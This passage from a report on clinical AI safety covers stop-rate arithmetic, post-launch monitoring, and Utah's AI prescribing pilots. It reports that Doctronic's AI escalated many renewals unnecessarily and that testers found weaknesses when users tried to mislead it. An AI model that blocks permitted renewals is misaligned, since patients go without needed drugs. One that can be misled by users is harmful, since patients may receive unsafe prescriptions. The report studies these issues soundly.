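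The meaning of the first rating can also be unclear. NHS England's template for the log has columns for "Initial Clinical Risk" and "Existing Controls". In *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025), Safehand, a firm that trains people in the standards, describes wide disagreement about what these terms mean. If the hospital assumed that doctors would check doses when it chose the first rating of 4, and then listed the same check as a reason to lower the rating to 2, it would count one safeguard twice.

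A log also has to stay current. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to record each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with version control or timestamps. For the dosing adviser, that means recording the evidence for each control, the date it was last tested, and the software version tested.

### Who does the checking

"The clinician" in the log could be the doctor who orders the drug, the nurse who sets the pump or the pharmacist who reviews the order. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) offers a method for finding such gaps. The method describes each responsibility as an actor and an occurrence, which can be a decision, action or omission, and maps how the responsibilities depend on one another. It adapts earlier methods in which reviewers test each link with prompts such as "late", "never", "unassigned", "duplicated" and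 "not communicated".

In the wrong-weight example, "duplicated" might apply because the doctor and the nurse each expect the other to confirm the weight. "Late" would apply if a pharmacist reviewed the order after the infusion had started. "Not communicated" would apply if the maker changed the dose limit in an update and nobody told the ward. The hospital can then name one person for each check and make sure that person has the time and information to do it.

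Ryan and colleagues apply the method to an AI tool that predicts complications in people with type 2 diabetes, covering both its development and its use by a clinician. They also use it to reexamine a fatal collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The diabetes example is useful for hospitals because it connects a clinician's task to decisions that engineers made long before. Both examples demonstrate the method but do not test whether organizations that use it have fewer accidents.

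### What "the clinician will check" is worth

The hospital can estimate harm from errors in the adviser's recommendations by multiplying the number of unsafe recommendations by the share not stopped and by the chance of injury. This is the same calculation as for the NOHARM ratings, but with counts instead of rates.

The table is based on the assumptions that 20 in every 1,000 recommendations are unsafe and that one in ten of the unsafe recommendations that are not caught injures a patient. The unit treats 500 patients with sepsis a year, and the AI makes 40 recommendations for each, or 20,000 a year.

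| | Stop rate 83% | Stop rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recommendations that get through, per 1,000 | 3.4 | 12 |
| Injuries per 1,000 recommendations | 0.34 | 1.2 |
| Injuries per year | about 7 | 24 |

The higher stop rate comes from the Imperial simulation. The lower one is hypothetical, but well within the range found in experiments on bad advice. The same software would injure three and a half times as many patients in the second hospital as in the first, and neither hospital could tell from the maker's documents which column it belonged in.

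In the hazard log, lowering the likelihood of a wrong dose from 4 to 2 means that the controls must reduce the risk a hundredfold. If the dose limit blocked 90 percent of unsafe doses and doctors stopped 83 percent of the rest, 1.7 percent would get through, a reduction of about 59 times. If doctors stopped 40 percent of the rest, 6 percent would get through, a reduction of about 17 times.

Even the first of those figures is too optimistic. Doctors in the simulation had an 83 percent success rate against extreme doses, which the limit would already have blocked. They would be left to catch moderate errors, like the dose based on the wrong weight. A hospital therefore shouldn't multiply the success rates of two controls unless it has measured the second on errors that got past the first.

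Averages can mislead for a similar reason. Suppose ten of the 20 unsafe recommendations are gross errors, of which doctors stop 95 percent, and ten are subtle, of which they stop 30 percent. If a gross error that doctors miss injures 30 percent of patients and a subtle one 5 percent, the expected number of injuries is 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.5. Using the average stop rate and average chance of injury would give 1.3. If the subtle errors were more dangerous, averaging would understate the harm, so the hospital should calculate expected injuries separately for each kind of error and then add them.

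### Measuring the stop rate locally

Published stop rates were measured with different staff and different errors, usually in calmer conditions. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* calls a nominal human check insufficient where clinicians cannot reliably detect errors, lack time to question the output or receive too many recommendations. Each of these conditions can vary between wards in the same hospital, and between day and night on the same ward.

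Measuring how often doctors stop unsafe recommendations may take more data than a hospital might expect. A random sample of 1,000 recommendations would contain about 20 unsafe ones. If doctors had stopped 17 of them, the true stop rate could be anywhere from about 64 to 95 percent. To estimate a rate near 83 percent to within five percentage points, reviewers would need about 217 unsafe recommendations, and they would have to read a random sample of nearly 11,000 to find that many.

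As a practical supplement, the hospital can run simulated cases that place real errors made by its own version of the adviser among mostly sound advice, and measure how many its doctors and nurses catch. This avoids exposing patients to planted errors. Staff will probably catch a larger share in simulation than on the ward, because they know they are being watched.

The stop rate can also fall as the tool improves. Suppose an update halves the number of unsafe recommendations from 20 to 10 per 1,000. If doctors check less carefully because they see fewer errors, and stop only 60 percent of them, four get through, compared with 3.4 before the update. The stop rate would have to stay above 66 percent for patients to benefit. Developers also tend to fix obvious errors first, so the remaining ones may be harder to spot even for a doctor who is as careful as before.

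Aviation had a comparable problem with autopilots. According to an issue brief from AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, autopilots in the 1970s and 1980s turned pilots into monitors, which led them to miss warnings, trust the automation too much and lose manual skill. Airlines and manufacturers needed research, redesign and training to reduce those errors. A hospital should therefore measure the stop rate again after a major improvement, even though that may be when it sees the least need to.

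### Why omissions escape the sum

The formula starts with unsafe recommendations, so it leaves out treatments that the adviser never mentions. If the screen shows a vasopressor dose of zero for a patient with very low blood pressure, a reviewer can count that as unsafe advice. But the adviser covers only two treatments, so if the patient needs a surgeon to drain an abscess, the screen shows no recommendation about it to accept or reject.

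Suppose 30 patients need a treatment that the adviser leaves out. Without the adviser, doctors would have given it to 27 of them. After seeing the adviser's sensible-looking advice, they give it to 24. Three more patients go without the treatment because of the adviser, and they don't appear in the hospital's record of overrides.

To find such cases, reviewers have to start with the patients. They could identify everyone whose arterial pressure stayed below 55 mm Hg for an hour, or who went to surgery later than the team had wanted, and check what the adviser displayed. Comparing these patients with similar ones from before the launch could indicate whether the adviser made omissions more common, although other changes in care can distort the comparison.

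### Silent running

Before showing any advice, the hospital can run the adviser silently on live data, as Imperial planned to do with the AI Clinician. Reviewers then assess the hidden recommendations, which gives a local estimate of the first number in the harm formula. The silent run also reveals missing readings, wrong units and breakdowns that would not show up in a test on tidy historical records.

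Silent running cannot measure the stop rate or any change in how doctors work, because nobody sees the advice. It can also miss rare errors. If reviewers find no tenfold overdose in 1,000 recommendations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or 60 a year in the invented unit. The upper dose limit is therefore still necessary after a trial that finds no such overdoses.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of legal and governance problems, recommends gradual deployment with trained users, explicit rules for overrides and a rollback plan that the hospital sets in advance. The dosing adviser could sensibly start with a few beds during the day, when senior doctors are present. The hospital would then have to measure the stop rate again at night before extending the adviser's use.

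### Monitoring after launch

Many hospitals do little of this once a tool is live. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None reported a formal mechanism for ongoing clinician oversight, though nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing. Yesil concludes that monitoring after launch was entirely absent, which is too strong, because a research paper can leave out how a hospital supervises its software. The finding is still worrying, because anyone copying one of these deployments would find no instructions for supervising it.

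According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, 58.1 percent of US hospitals in a national sample monitored AI after implementation in 2024, and most of those did not continuously check for drift, a gradual change in a model's performance. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of 39 sources, found only one guideline on such monitoring, with limited advice on what to measure.

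If doctors rejected 30 percent of recommendations in January and 15 percent in June, the advice may have improved or the doctors may have stopped checking it. The override rate cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the hospital has to continue the independent reviews it used to measure the stop rate. Reviewing a hundred recommendations a week would take about five hours at three minutes each. A year of reviews would include about 104 unsafe recommendations, enough to estimate a stop rate near 83 percent to within about seven points.

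Death counts vary too much by chance to reveal this harm in a single unit. If 20 percent of the 500 patients normally die, the unit expects 100 deaths a year, but chance alone could produce about 83 to 117. Even if all seven injuries in the earlier table were fatal, they would not stand out in the total. The hospital can detect problems sooner by tracking events that the advice affects more directly, such as hours of untreated low blood pressure or sudden jumps in vasopressor dose.

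Drift can begin without any change to the software. A laboratory may replace an analyzer, the unit may start to admit sicker patients, or doctors may adopt a new sepsis protocol. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 model whose area under the curve averaged about 0.70 over 19 weeks but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 in different periods. A hospital that looked only at the average would miss the weaker periods, but if it reacted to every dip, it would often be responding to random variation. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system may also remain accurate on average while it gets worse for one hospital, patient group or generation of equipment.

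### Version changes

The same review recommends that hospitals treat every model update as a formal change, with validation criteria, documented approval and a way to restore the old version. The hospital could keep several hundred past cases, including every known failure, and run them through each new version before release. Doctors would review each case in which the recommendation changed. If an update changes many doses, the hospital should repeat the silent run. The contract must require the vendor to announce updates, because a vendor that hosts the model could otherwise replace it without telling the hospital.

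Errors can also be discovered years later. Oskrochi cites a fault in QRISK2, a cardiovascular risk calculator, in which software matched medical codes wrongly. Clinicians had to review seven years' worth of patients with incorrect scores. A hospital can do such a review only if it has recorded the software version, inputs and output for each patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends recording the clinician's interpretation too when the output materially affects care.

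### Incident reports

Staff need a way to report bad advice even when someone caught it in time. AHRQ advises hospitals to define what counts as an AI-related safety event, add AI categories to their incident reporting systems and give frontline staff a way to flag worrying output. Without an AI category, staff would file a "wrong vasopressor dose" with ordinary prescribing errors, and nobody would notice that ten such errors began with the same software. AHRQ also advises hospitals to compare the tool's performance with the vendor's figures.

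Some problems are too rare for one hospital to recognize. ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, has collected reports of faulty medical devices since 1972. In August 2026 it extended its reporting network to errors and near misses involving AI. Its staff investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and can warn manufacturers, regulators and other hospitals.

ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31 percent had encountered AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34 percent had not, and 35 percent were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to estimate how common such errors are, and it counts only what respondents noticed. The large share who were unsure is probably the most useful result, because the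 respondents were mostly people responsible for knowing about such errors.

Voluntary reports cannot give an error rate, since nobody knows how many errors go unreported or how often staff used the tool. *Toward a responsible future* (2024), based on workshops with more than 200 participants, called for national safety monitoring of AI decision support. On 6 October 2026, the UK government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI regulation in health care, including a shift from one-off approval toward continuous monitoring, according to National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing*. The plans concern medical devices, so hospitals will still need their own arrangements for other software.

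### When to switch it off

The hospital should decide before launch what would make it suspend the adviser, because staff who rely on a tool will find reasons to keep it running. Some events justify suspending it at once, such as advice based on another patient's readings or a displayed dose above the limit. Others justify suspension only when they cross a statistical threshold.

In the weekly sample of 100 recommendations, the hospital expects two unsafe ones. It could suspend the adviser whenever reviewers find six or more. If the true rate stayed at 2 percent, this rule would cause a false alarm about once every 65 weeks. If the rate tripled to 6 percent, each weekly sample would have a slightly better than even chance of triggering a suspension, so the adviser would typically run for about two weeks before it was suspended. A threshold of four would detect the change sooner but cause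 a false alarm about every seven weeks.

Someone on every shift needs the authority to suspend the adviser without waiting for a committee or the vendor. Suspending it creates the third hazard in the log, and doctors who have followed its doses for a year may be slower to choose their own. The unit should therefore rehearse the written dosing protocol regularly, including at night, so that staff can manage without the adviser.

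## Where AI is allowed, or proposed, to decide without a clinician

A hospital that measures its stop rate may find that clinicians miss many of the AI's errors. It can try to improve their checking, or it can consider delegation, which means letting the AI act on a defined class of cases without a clinician approving each one. Researchers in England have proposed criteria for choosing those cases, and Utah is letting companies test prescribing software with less clinician oversight at each stage. Nobody has yet shown that patients do as well under either arrangement as when a clinician decides.

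### The case against advisory-only operation

In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) argue that keeping AI in a purely supportive role limits what it can contribute. They find little evidence that AI support improves clinicians' overall performance, and they cite research in which it made diagnosis less sensitive or anchored doctors to a particular answer. Checking every output also gives busy clinicians another task. Jia and colleagues expect better results from sending each case to whichever of the two, clinician or AI, handles it best, because people and software tend to make different mistakes.

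Other evidence also supports letting AI decide without a clinician. In the NOHARM study, physicians with an AI assistant scored below many models working alone, and a clinician who reviews sound advice can delete part of it. Lawton, Porter and Habli are among the researchers behind the proposal, but they also concluded from Shared CAIRE that AI should for now inform without recommending. Both positions reduce the number of cases in which a clinician has to catch mistakes in an AI's recommendation.

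The safety a hospital loses by removing the clinician depends on the share of unsafe decisions that clinicians stop. If they stop 83 percent, as in the Imperial simulation, 17 percent get through, so removing the clinicians multiplies the unsafe decisions that reach patients by about six. If they stop only 27 percent, as the emergency doctors did with wrongly expanded abbreviations, removing them multiplies the number by 1.4. To avoid any increase, a hospital would have to delegate only cases in which the AI's error rate is lower by the same factor, and it would need a way to recognize those cases in advance.

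The best direct evidence that Jia and colleagues cite is a breast screening study by Leibig and colleagues. The AI reported mammograms alone when it was confident they were normal and left the rest to radiologists, warning them if they missed a lesion it was confident about. This raised sensitivity by 2.6 percent and specificity by 1.0 percent compared with radiologists alone, which is unusual because raising one normally lowers the other. But the analysis was retrospective, so it cannot show how radiologists would behave if they no longer saw many of the normal cases.

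### Six factors for choosing what to delegate

Jia and colleagues, from York and Coventry, propose sending each case to the AI alone, to a clinician alone, or to a clinician who also sees the AI's prediction. Earlier schemes made this choice mainly by the AI's confidence. Jia and colleagues argue that some decisions matter too much to delegate however confident the AI is, and they propose using six factors instead.

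Their example is COBIx, software that classifies digital slides of colon and rectal biopsies as normal or as one of four kinds of abnormal. Large bowel biopsies make up about 10 percent of the tissue samples laboratories receive, and 30 to 40 percent of them are normal.

| Factor | Question for the designers | Answer for COBIx |
|---|---|---|
| Type of task | Can they define the input, the output and the patients exactly? | Adult biopsies with a standard stain; blurred slides, other tissue and inadequate samples go to a pathologist |
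| Clinical context | Does the AI lack information that would change the answer? | Patients with a relevant transplant history, or an abnormal endoscopy, go to a pathologist |
| Criticality | How much does each output affect the patient's care? | A pathologist sees every abnormal result, even if the abnormal area is tiny |
| AI confidence | Does the score reflect how often the AI is right? | The AI reports alone only above a set threshold |
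| AI failure modes | Which cases within its scope does it get wrong? | If it proved poor at spotting a bowel infection called spirochetosis, suspected cases would go to a pathologist |
| Human failure modes | Where do clinicians tend to go wrong? | Not used, because pathologists' errors are too varied |

COBIx would issue a report without a pathologist only if it classed the biopsy as normal with high confidence, the endoscopist had seen nothing abnormal, and nothing in the patient's history ruled out using the software. If it classed a slide as abnormal with high confidence, a pathologist would see the prediction with the slide. If the classification was uncertain, the pathologist could ask to see the prediction.

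This is a proposed workflow. Jia and colleagues give no error rate for COBIx and no estimate of how many biopsies it could report alone. Two of the researchers co-founded Histofy, which develops AI for pathology, and own shares in it.

They also write, incorrectly, that regulators have approved no device for autonomous use. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease without a clinician reading the image. They consider radiology and pathology better candidates for autonomous AI than intensive care, where a patient's condition can change from hour to hour. IDx-DR supports that view, since it answers one question from one kind of image.

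### How far the endoscopy check protects patients

The most useful safeguard in the COBIx workflow is the comparison with the endoscopy, because it uses information the software does not have. Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 biopsies, 650 of them abnormal, and the AI classifies 2 percent of the abnormal ones as normal with high confidence, making 13 errors. If the endoscopist saw something wrong in 80 percent of those 13 patients, a pathologist would review about ten of the slides and the AI would report the other three as normal.

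But both checks can miss some diseases. In microscopic colitis, a cause of chronic diarrhea, the bowel usually looks normal through the endoscope, so doctors take biopsies from normal-looking bowel to find it. A normal endoscopy would then support the AI's mistake. A laboratory could send all biopsies from patients with chronic diarrhea to a pathologist, but it would have to think of that rule beforehand, just as the hazards for the AI Clinician had to be identified in advance.

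The confidence threshold must also be set carefully, because a well-calibrated score of 0.9 means the AI is wrong in one in ten such cases, which is far too often for reports that nobody reads. Neural networks also tend to be overconfident, including on slides unlike those in their training data. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 automatic reports missed a disease, pathologists would have to reread about 3,000 of them and find no misses.

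Delegation might also save less time than it seems to. If a pathologist takes two minutes over a normal biopsy and six over an abnormal one, the 1,000 biopsies in the example take about 77 hours. Reporting 250 normal ones automatically would remove a quarter of the cases but only 11 percent of the time. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also raise a concern about training, because trainees learn from simple cases. A pathologist who rarely sees a normal colon may forget how much normal tissue varies and start to diagnose disease too often.

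### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive certain state rules for a company while it tests a product. In January 2026 the state announced the first such agreement for prescriptions, with Doctronic. The company's AI may renew nearly 200 common drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, for up to 90 days at a time, but may not start a drug or change a dose. The patient verifies their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The software then checks a prescription database and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. It must refer complicated cases to a physician, and a pharmacist can refer any renewal to one too.

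Utah has since added prescribing pilots by at least three other companies. Legion Health's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, and must hand over to a human if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Nolla Health's AI has been allowed to issue new prescriptions since 5 October 2026. It treats adults with non-severe acne, choosing from preapproved topical treatments using facial photographs and structured answers, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives a starting price of $4.99 a month. August AI plans to authorize routine refills but had not begun by early October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology.

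The Doctronic, Legion and Nolla pilots all loosen oversight in stages.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician approves each prescription first | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| Physician reviews a sample | 5 to 10 percent, monthly | Random sample, monthly | Weekly |

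The first stage is in effect advisory-only, since nothing reaches the pharmacy without a physician's approval. Doctronic was still in that stage seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Its results so far therefore do not show how patients fare when no physician approves their renewals.

### Doctronic's first results

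In the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the physician wanted more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases.

The 91 percent figure is the better measure. The second physician saw only the cases the first had objected to, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fair test would also have given the second physician some renewals the first had approved. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review.

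Neither figure would have been enough for Legion, which needs more than 98 percent agreement to leave its first stage and more than 99 percent to leave the second. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists the agreement rate among Doctronic's benchmarks but sets no minimum, so the company and the state have to decide what counts as success after seeing the results.

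The AI was also sometimes too cautious. Physicians considered 31 percent of its clinical escalations unnecessary, which is at most about 9 percent of all requests. These errors matter too, because a patient who runs out of a blood thinner may have a stroke. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. That could be right, but reviews of the old settings would be weaker evidence about the new ones.

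About three months into the pilot, the state reported that it had heard of no serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as posing at most a minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system. The state did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit. Neither the state nor Nolla appears to have published results from the acne pilot by December 2026.

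### Why acne is a safer place to start

Nolla's AI can choose only from a set list of treatments, so it cannot invent one or prescribe a tenfold overdose of a heart drug. If a cream irritates the skin, the patient can usually stop using it and recover. Most wrong choices will therefore mean some discomfort, expense and a few weeks of poor treatment.

Even a short menu does not prevent every serious error. The AI could prescribe an acne cream for a condition that only resembles acne, delaying the right diagnosis. If the menu includes a retinoid, which doctors generally avoid prescribing in pregnancy, the patient's safety would depend on a truthful, up-to-date answer to one question about pregnancy.

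Doctronic's list is much riskier, although its AI only renews prescriptions that a doctor started. The 192 items include the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat that can itself cause dangerous rhythms in patients who have developed heart disease. A patient may not know that their health has changed. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that a pharmacist can take the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but the AI cannot.

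Some drugs on the list are also riskier to renew than the word "renewal" suggests. Starting an acne cream can be safer than renewing flecainide, so a hospital should classify a delegated task by its worst plausible consequence and how easily staff could reverse it, more than by whether the prescription is new.

### What 100 and 500 patients can show

Suppose Nolla's AI makes a serious error in a share p of patients. The chance that it makes none in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

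p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Patients without a serious error | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If an AI made no serious errors in its first 100 patients, its true rate could therefore still be one in 34. After 500 patients without one, the true rate could still be about one in 167, or 60 serious errors among 10,000 patients. An AI that made a serious error in one patient in 500 would have a 37 percent chance of making none in its first 500 patients.

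That may be acceptable for mild acne. If a serious error means a bad rash or a delayed appointment, few people would demand proof of a rate below one in 1,000. For a blood thinner, 0.6 percent would be alarming. Because the same numbers can justify delegation for one drug but not another, a regulator should decide how much harm it would tolerate before choosing the size of each stage.

The bound also holds only if the reviewers recognize every serious error. If they recognize half, the upper bound after 500 patients doubles to about 1.2 percent. Nolla's reviewers may well miss some, because the photographs and questionnaire contain little information that the AI did not already have. A follow-up call a month later would reveal more errors. The physicians overseeing the pilot include Nolla's chief medical adviser, so the state would also need someone independent to check a sample of their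 reviews.

Nolla says that clinicians agree with more than 96 percent of its AI's recommendations. At that rate, physicians would disagree with up to 20 of the first 500 prescriptions, and the safety of the service depends on what was wrong with those 20. If the clinicians saw the AI's choice before making their own, automation bias may have raised the agreement rate.

The average could hide a problem in one group. If 50 of the 500 patients had dark skin, on which acne can look different, a perfect record among them would leave an upper bound of 5.8 percent. Doctronic's pilot has the same problem with drugs, because the agreement requires only 250 patients in total for 192 listed items, little more than one patient per item. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) differs from the agreement, reporting that physicians would review 250 prescriptions in each drug class.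 That would be a much better test, with 2,250 reviews across the list's nine classes.

### When physicians review only a sample

Reviewing every prescription soon after it is issued can limit harm. In Nolla's second stage, physicians are to do this daily, so they could warn a patient who has used the wrong cream once or twice. Under Doctronic's agreement, physicians in the second stage review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare describes that stage as a check of 10 percent of cases.

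Sampling in the last stage does little for the individual patient, because physicians never review most prescriptions. It can reveal a change in the error rate, but slowly. Suppose an AI issues 2,000 renewals a month and ten contain a serious error. A 5 percent sample would have about a 40 percent chance of including at least one of the ten, and a 10 percent sample about 65 percent. Physicians could improve those odds by reviewing more of the high-risk renewals, such as every renewal of a blood thinner, and fewer vitamin renewals.

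### Objections to the pilots

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the launch. It argued that each refill is a clinical decision, in which a physician checks for side effects, for interactions, and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep refilling without that assessment can stay on outdated treatment for years. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the board.

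The state refused. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that the AI must ask about the matters the board listed, and that patients must see a clinician at regular intervals. This is a good reason not to stop the first stage, but it does not answer the objection to the later ones. The board's argument also assumes that physicians reassess patients properly at each refill, whereas Doctronic's proposal claims that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, the AI's questions could be an improvement, and a comparison with ordinary refills would show whether they are. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

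The legal position is also unsettled. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She also asked whether Nolla's product is a medical device that needs FDA review.

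Patients who are harmed can still sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla preserves their remedies under any law it does not expressly waive, and states that the waiver is not an endorsement. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello of Stanford University says courts have not worked out whether the company takes on the responsibility of the doctor who normally signs. Doctronic's renewals still carry a physician's name. The state has agreed not to discipline that physician merely for being the named prescriber, but this does not protect the physician from a lawsuit. Jia and colleagues expect delegation to relieve frontline clinicians of unfair blame, but warn that the blame could shift to the company clinicians who audit the AI's work.

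### A simulated emergency

In *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm*, Monzani, Barra and colleagues (2026) had twelve specialists in childhood diabetes each manage a simulated case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. A GPT-4 chatbot with access to current guidelines advised them. The paper concludes that AI is not ready to lead treatment of the condition, but the simulation did not test this because the AI only gave advice.

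The specialists found the chatbot a burden. They rated its efficiency at −1.2 and its dependability at −1.1 on a scale from −3 to 3. They had to enter precise, timed data, read long answers and verify them when they were busiest. Monzani and colleagues did not report treatment errors or patient outcomes, and they had no comparison group without AI. The specialists had also helped to write Italy's treatment guidelines, so they needed the chatbot less than most doctors would.

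This evidence counts against the advisory role at least as much as against delegation. A tool that makes a specialist type in data and check paragraphs during an emergency has the drawback that Jia and colleagues describe. An AI that received readings directly from the monitors would avoid the typing, but it would also act on false readings. Monzani and colleagues give the example of a potassium result from a sample in which red blood cells had burst. Burst cells raise the reading, so a dangerously low potassium level can look normal, and insulin would then lower the level further. A nurse who had trouble drawing the blood might suspect the result. Software without that information would need a rule to repeat the test before acting, and it might need many such rules in an emergency.

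### Withdrawing the AI's authority

In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) place clinical AI on five levels of autonomy and argue that its permission to act should be revocable. They propose an "automation scope of practice" that records what the AI may do and under what conditions, much as a license does for a clinician. An autonomy safety case links that permission to evidence from the site where the AI is used. If the conditions are no longer met, the organization can withhold an action, downgrade the AI's authority or suspend it. They do not claim to have shown that delegated action is safe, and they consider it reasonable to keep many tasks advisory.

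In the acne service, withholding would mean that the AI issued no prescription when a photograph was blurred or an answer contradicted the patient's record. Downgrading would again require a physician to approve every prescription, for example after an update or a rise in disagreements. Suspension would stop the service. Utah can modify or cancel the Doctronic pilot, but it, like a hospital, could act faster if it set a trigger in advance.

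A downgrade also requires enough physicians to review the AI's prescriptions. If the AI were issuing 5,000 prescriptions a month, reviewing each for three minutes would take 250 hours. A company that had cut its medical staff to the number needed to review a weekly sample could not provide those hours at short notice, so it would have to turn patients away or rush the reviews. An organization that delegates decisions to AI should therefore keep enough clinicians on call to take them back, and subtract the cost of those clinicians from the AI's savings.
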